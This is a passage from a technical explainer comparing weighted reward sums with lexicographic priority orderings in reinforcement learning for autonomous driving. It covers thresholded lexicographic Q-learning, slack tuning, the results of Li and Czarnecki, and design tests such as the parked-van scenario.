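In the parked-van example, progress differs by up to 180 m. For a 1 cm lane violation to outweigh that difference, the lane weight has to exceed 18,000 per metre. A clearance rule ranked above the lane rule needs a weight of about 1.1 million per metre, because a 1 cm difference in clearance has to outweigh both 0.6 m of lane violation and all the progress. A critic trained on this reward has to estimate returns in the hundreds of thousands accurately enough to distinguish one metre of progress. Clipping the reward would destroy the priority order.

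No finite weight $W$ reproduces the ordering exactly, because the sum ranks the drive with more progress higher whenever the difference $d$ is smaller than $M/W$. With a weight of 18,000, a lane violation of 5 mm subtracts 90, which the 180 m of progress outweighs. For driving this is arguably an advantage, as hardly anyone would want a car to wait behind a van to avoid crossing a line by 5 mm.

### Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning

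Another method keeps the objectives separate and builds the tolerance into the choice of actions. Q-learning estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in state $s$, namely the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning learns one such value per objective. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to city driving with neural networks. At each step, their agent does the following:

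1. It starts with all available actions.
2. It finds the action with the highest value for the most important objective.
3. It keeps every action whose value is no more than a set slack below that maximum.
4. It repeats the second and third steps for the next objective, using only the actions that are left.
5. After the last objective, it picks one of the remaining actions at random.

Suppose the slack is 0.2 for safety and for traffic rules, and the last objective prefers more speed.

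| Action | Safety value | Traffic-rule value |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | −0.02 | −0.40 |
| Brake gently | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Hold speed | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Accelerate | −0.60 | 0 |

The best safety value is −0.02, so every action with a safety value of at least −0.22 stays, which rules out accelerating. Among the remaining actions, the best traffic-rule value is −0.05, and hard braking is removed because its value is too far below that. The agent then holds its speed, the faster of the two actions left.

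The ordering replaces the weights, but the safety slack now determines how cautiously the car drives. With no slack, the agent always brakes hard, because ties between learned values almost never occur. With a slack of 0.1, it brakes gently, and with 0.6, it accelerates.

During training, each objective's network learns in the usual way, except that it considers only the next actions that the higher-priority objectives allow. Changes in the safety values also change the set of allowed actions, so the training targets for the lower-priority objectives keep shifting until the safety values settle.

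#### Why the slack is relative

The original method, which Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed in 1998, used a fixed threshold $\tau$ for each objective and treated all values above it as equal. Li and Czarnecki warn that its policies can be arbitrarily bad, even when a policy that meets every threshold exists. It is also sensitive to errors in the network. For a safe state, the error has to stay below

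$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)\tau$$

With a threshold of −0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, that is 0.002, far more accuracy than such networks usually achieve.

Measuring the slack from the best available action avoids the fixed threshold and guarantees that the agent's return for an objective is at most the slack divided by $1-\gamma$ below the best that the higher-priority objectives allow. The bound is loose because the agent can use the full slack at every step. With a slack of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent can lose up to 20 in return, while a collision subtracts only 1.

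*Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) puts safety above speed and sets the safety threshold as a multiple of the best value instead. This can fail when values are negative. If the best value is −10 and the factor is 0.9, the threshold is −9 and no other action can pass, so the speed objective never affects the choice of action. If the best value is close to zero, the threshold leaves almost no slack.

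#### The agent of Li and Czarnecki

Their agent drove in SUMO, on a map where a minor road crosses a major one. It chose among nine actions for speed and lane changes, and its objectives had this order:

| Priority | Objective | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valid lane changes | Hand-written; excludes changes into missing lanes or inside the junction |
| 2 | Safety | Learned; −1 for a collision, or if TTC to any vehicle is below 3 s and still falling |
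| 3 | Traffic rules | Learned; −1 for failing to yield, −0.02 for not proceeding with right of way, up to −1 for the wrong lane |
| 4 | Comfort and speed | Hand-written; prefers moderate acceleration up to the speed limit |

Both learned objectives had a slack of 0.2 during training. For the safety objective, this meant an action could have a 20-percentage-point higher chance of an immediate penalty and still count as good enough. Li and Czarnecki adjusted the safety slack by hand before testing.

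The safety rule contains a weaker form of the cutoff that permits the constant-TTC approach. As described, the penalty applies only while TTC is falling, so a car that holds TTC at 2 s is not penalized. The code has further exceptions for when the TTC estimate is unreliable.

Li and Czarnecki compared three agents over 1,000 random drives each. The first learned from a weighted sum of the same rewards, and the second used the ordering. The third also used the ordering, but estimated safety separately for each of up to 32 surrounding vehicles and took the lowest value.

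| Agent | Collisions | Failures to yield | Wrong lane for the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ordering | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ordering, separate value for each vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| The same agent on an unfamiliar ring road | 3.5% | 0.4% | – |

The ordering agents did much better than the weighted sum, and trying other weights did not noticeably help the weighted sum. But the second and third agents also used separate networks for safety and traffic rules, and hand-written code for the other two objectives, which makes the task easier to learn whatever the priorities are. The drop in collision rate from 10.9% to 3.6% came from the separate vehicle values, with the ordering unchanged. One collision in every 28 drives is also a poor result for an agent that puts safety above traffic rules.

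In this test, only the weighted-sum agent stalled. Its collision rate fell for a while during training because it stopped abruptly in the middle of the road and waited for the traffic to clear. The slack partly protected the ordering agents from this by letting them use the speed objective to choose among all actions of similar safety. The small penalty for not using the right of way also added a slight incentive to make progress to the third priority.

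*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which shares only its main title with the theoretical study, moves further towards rulebooks. It notes that many agents with separate objectives still combine them with weights when choosing an action, which can undo the intended priorities. Its method builds a pre-order into the learning, so the priorities guide both what the agent learns and how it acts.

### Deciding between an ordering and weights

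The strongest argument for an ordering is that people can discuss it. A regulator can say that clearance from pedestrians comes before lane keeping, but could hardly defend weighting the two 3.7 to 1. An ordering also keeps the objectives separate, and Li and Czarnecki point out that an engineer can therefore reuse a learned safety objective when the traffic rules change, or replace a learned objective with a hand-written one. With a weighted sum, changing the weights means retraining the whole agent.

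The slack still needs tuning, which weakens the claim that orderings save that work. But it is easier to interpret than a weight because it has the same unit as the objective. A safety engineer can argue about "at most one extra collision per million kilometres", for example. The slack has to limit the total over the whole drive, not each step. Even an extra collision risk of one in a million, accepted at each of ten steps per second, adds up to a 3.5% chance of a collision within an hour.

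The rigidity of a single priority order is harder to fix. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) lets the order change with the situation, so progress could outrank lane keeping behind a parked van but not on an open road. The contexts are also ranked, and when their policies conflict, the method adapts the lower-ranked context's policy. Switching between contexts adds another threshold. If the "blocked" context ends as soon as the car moves, lane keeping outranks progress again halfway round the van, and the car may pull back in behind it.

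An engineer can get most of the benefit of a priority ordering by ranking only the objectives that nobody wants to trade, such as putting avoiding collisions above comfort. Below those, a weighted sum can handle progress, comfort and small lane deviations, which good drivers trade against one another. CaRL uses a simple version of this, with violations that end the drive and factors that reduce progress.

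Before using an ordering that places any rule above progress, designers should test it in at least two scenes, one with a van that will never move and one with a queue at a red light. The car should pass the van and wait behind the queue. If it waits behind both, some rule above progress needs an exception or a tolerance. If it passes both, the detector for blocked lanes is too crude.
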